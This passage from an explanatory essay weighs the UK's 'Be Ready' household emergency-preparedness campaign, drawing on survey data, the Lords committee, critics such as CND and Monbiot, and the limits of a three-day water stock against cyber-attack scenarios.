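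In the 2026 survey, 19% of respondents said they avoided thinking about emergencies because it was stressful or worrying. But 84% thought it was important for the government to tell them how to prepare, and the same share wanted to know about the government's own plans.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee drew the opposite conclusion from ministers. Its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, calls on the government to "stop being squeamish" about the threats the country faces and argues that the public would respond to honesty with trust. The committee hoped Be Ready would be a constructive start but thought the government appeared complacent. Later that month, PoliticsHome's opinion article *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026) warned that half-truths might do more harm than good.

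The survey supports more openness, although people who want information may not stay calm once they have it. Panic buying is the more concrete danger. If everybody in a town tries to buy 36 litres of water on the day the taps fail, the shops will run out within hours. Buying gradually beforehand avoids that, so plain advice before a crisis is less risky than a warning during one.

### Whether the campaign shifts responsibility from the state

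The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) objects that Be Ready focuses on households while the government's own policies make the country less safe. CND's *‘Be Ready’ won’t keep us safe. We need to ‘Protest and Survive’* (2026) compares Be Ready with Protect and Survive, the 1980s campaign that told people to shelter from a nuclear attack behind a door leaned against a wall. The comparison is unfair, because the bottled water on Be Ready's checklist would help if the water supply failed.

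In *DIY Disasters*, Monbiot (2026) applies a stronger version of the argument to the earlier Prepare website. He accepts that the advice is rational but objects that households cannot make up for a government that neglects its own job. The website's advice includes packing a bag in case of flooding, for instance, while developers build one in nine new homes in areas at risk of flooding.

Cyber attacks fit his argument well. Storing 36 litres of water makes a family more comfortable during an attack, but only the water company can make an attack less likely.

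Most of the public seem to want both the government and households to prepare. In the 2026 survey, 82% said the UK government had all or much of the responsibility for preparing for local emergencies, and 31% said the same about themselves. Verian found that 66% believed citizens had a role as well as the government. Household advice becomes a problem only if ministers treat it as a substitute for regulating operators, which the campaign does not require.

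Oxley (2026), in *The Government aims to build 'whole society resilience'*, thinks the debate leaves out the communities between the state and the individual. 71% of adults say they would volunteer to help their neighbourhood recover, but only 19% know of a local group that works on emergencies, and only 17% belong to a neighbourhood messaging group.

### Three days of supplies and months of recovery

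Recovery takes several months in the register's water scenario. If the taps stayed dry for 90 days of that, a family of four would need 1,080 litres just to drink, or 3,600 litres at 10 litres per person per day, and no campaign could sensibly ask households to store that much.

Household supplies are useful until organised help arrives. If that help is due within 24 hours, as official planning has assumed, a three-day stock allows for a two-day delay. This would matter most if attackers hit several companies at once. Three days would also have covered much of the 2023 outage in Ireland, and would cover most outages caused by burst mains and storms. These shorter outages are far more common than the register's scenario and are probably the best reason to buy the water.

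After that, people depend on deliveries. The required minimum of 10 litres per person per day is 40 litres for a family of four. If the water comes from a collection point, somebody has to carry 40 kilograms home every day, which many older or disabled people could not do. Swapping contact details with neighbours, as the checklist suggests, is free and might help more by the second week than any stored supplies.

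Bottled water would also help if an attacker altered the chemical treatment, but only once the water company had noticed and told people to stop drinking from the tap. It would not help with blocked sewers or the closure of a hospital or school.

The checklist is less useful against the register's other attacks. If a data centre failed, cash and a printed list of medicines could get a family through several days of broken payments and missing records. An FM radio would help in a widespread digital breakdown, unless broadcasting failed too, as it does in the register's scenario. If police forces had to disconnect their systems, almost nothing a household could store would make up for a slower response to a 999 call.
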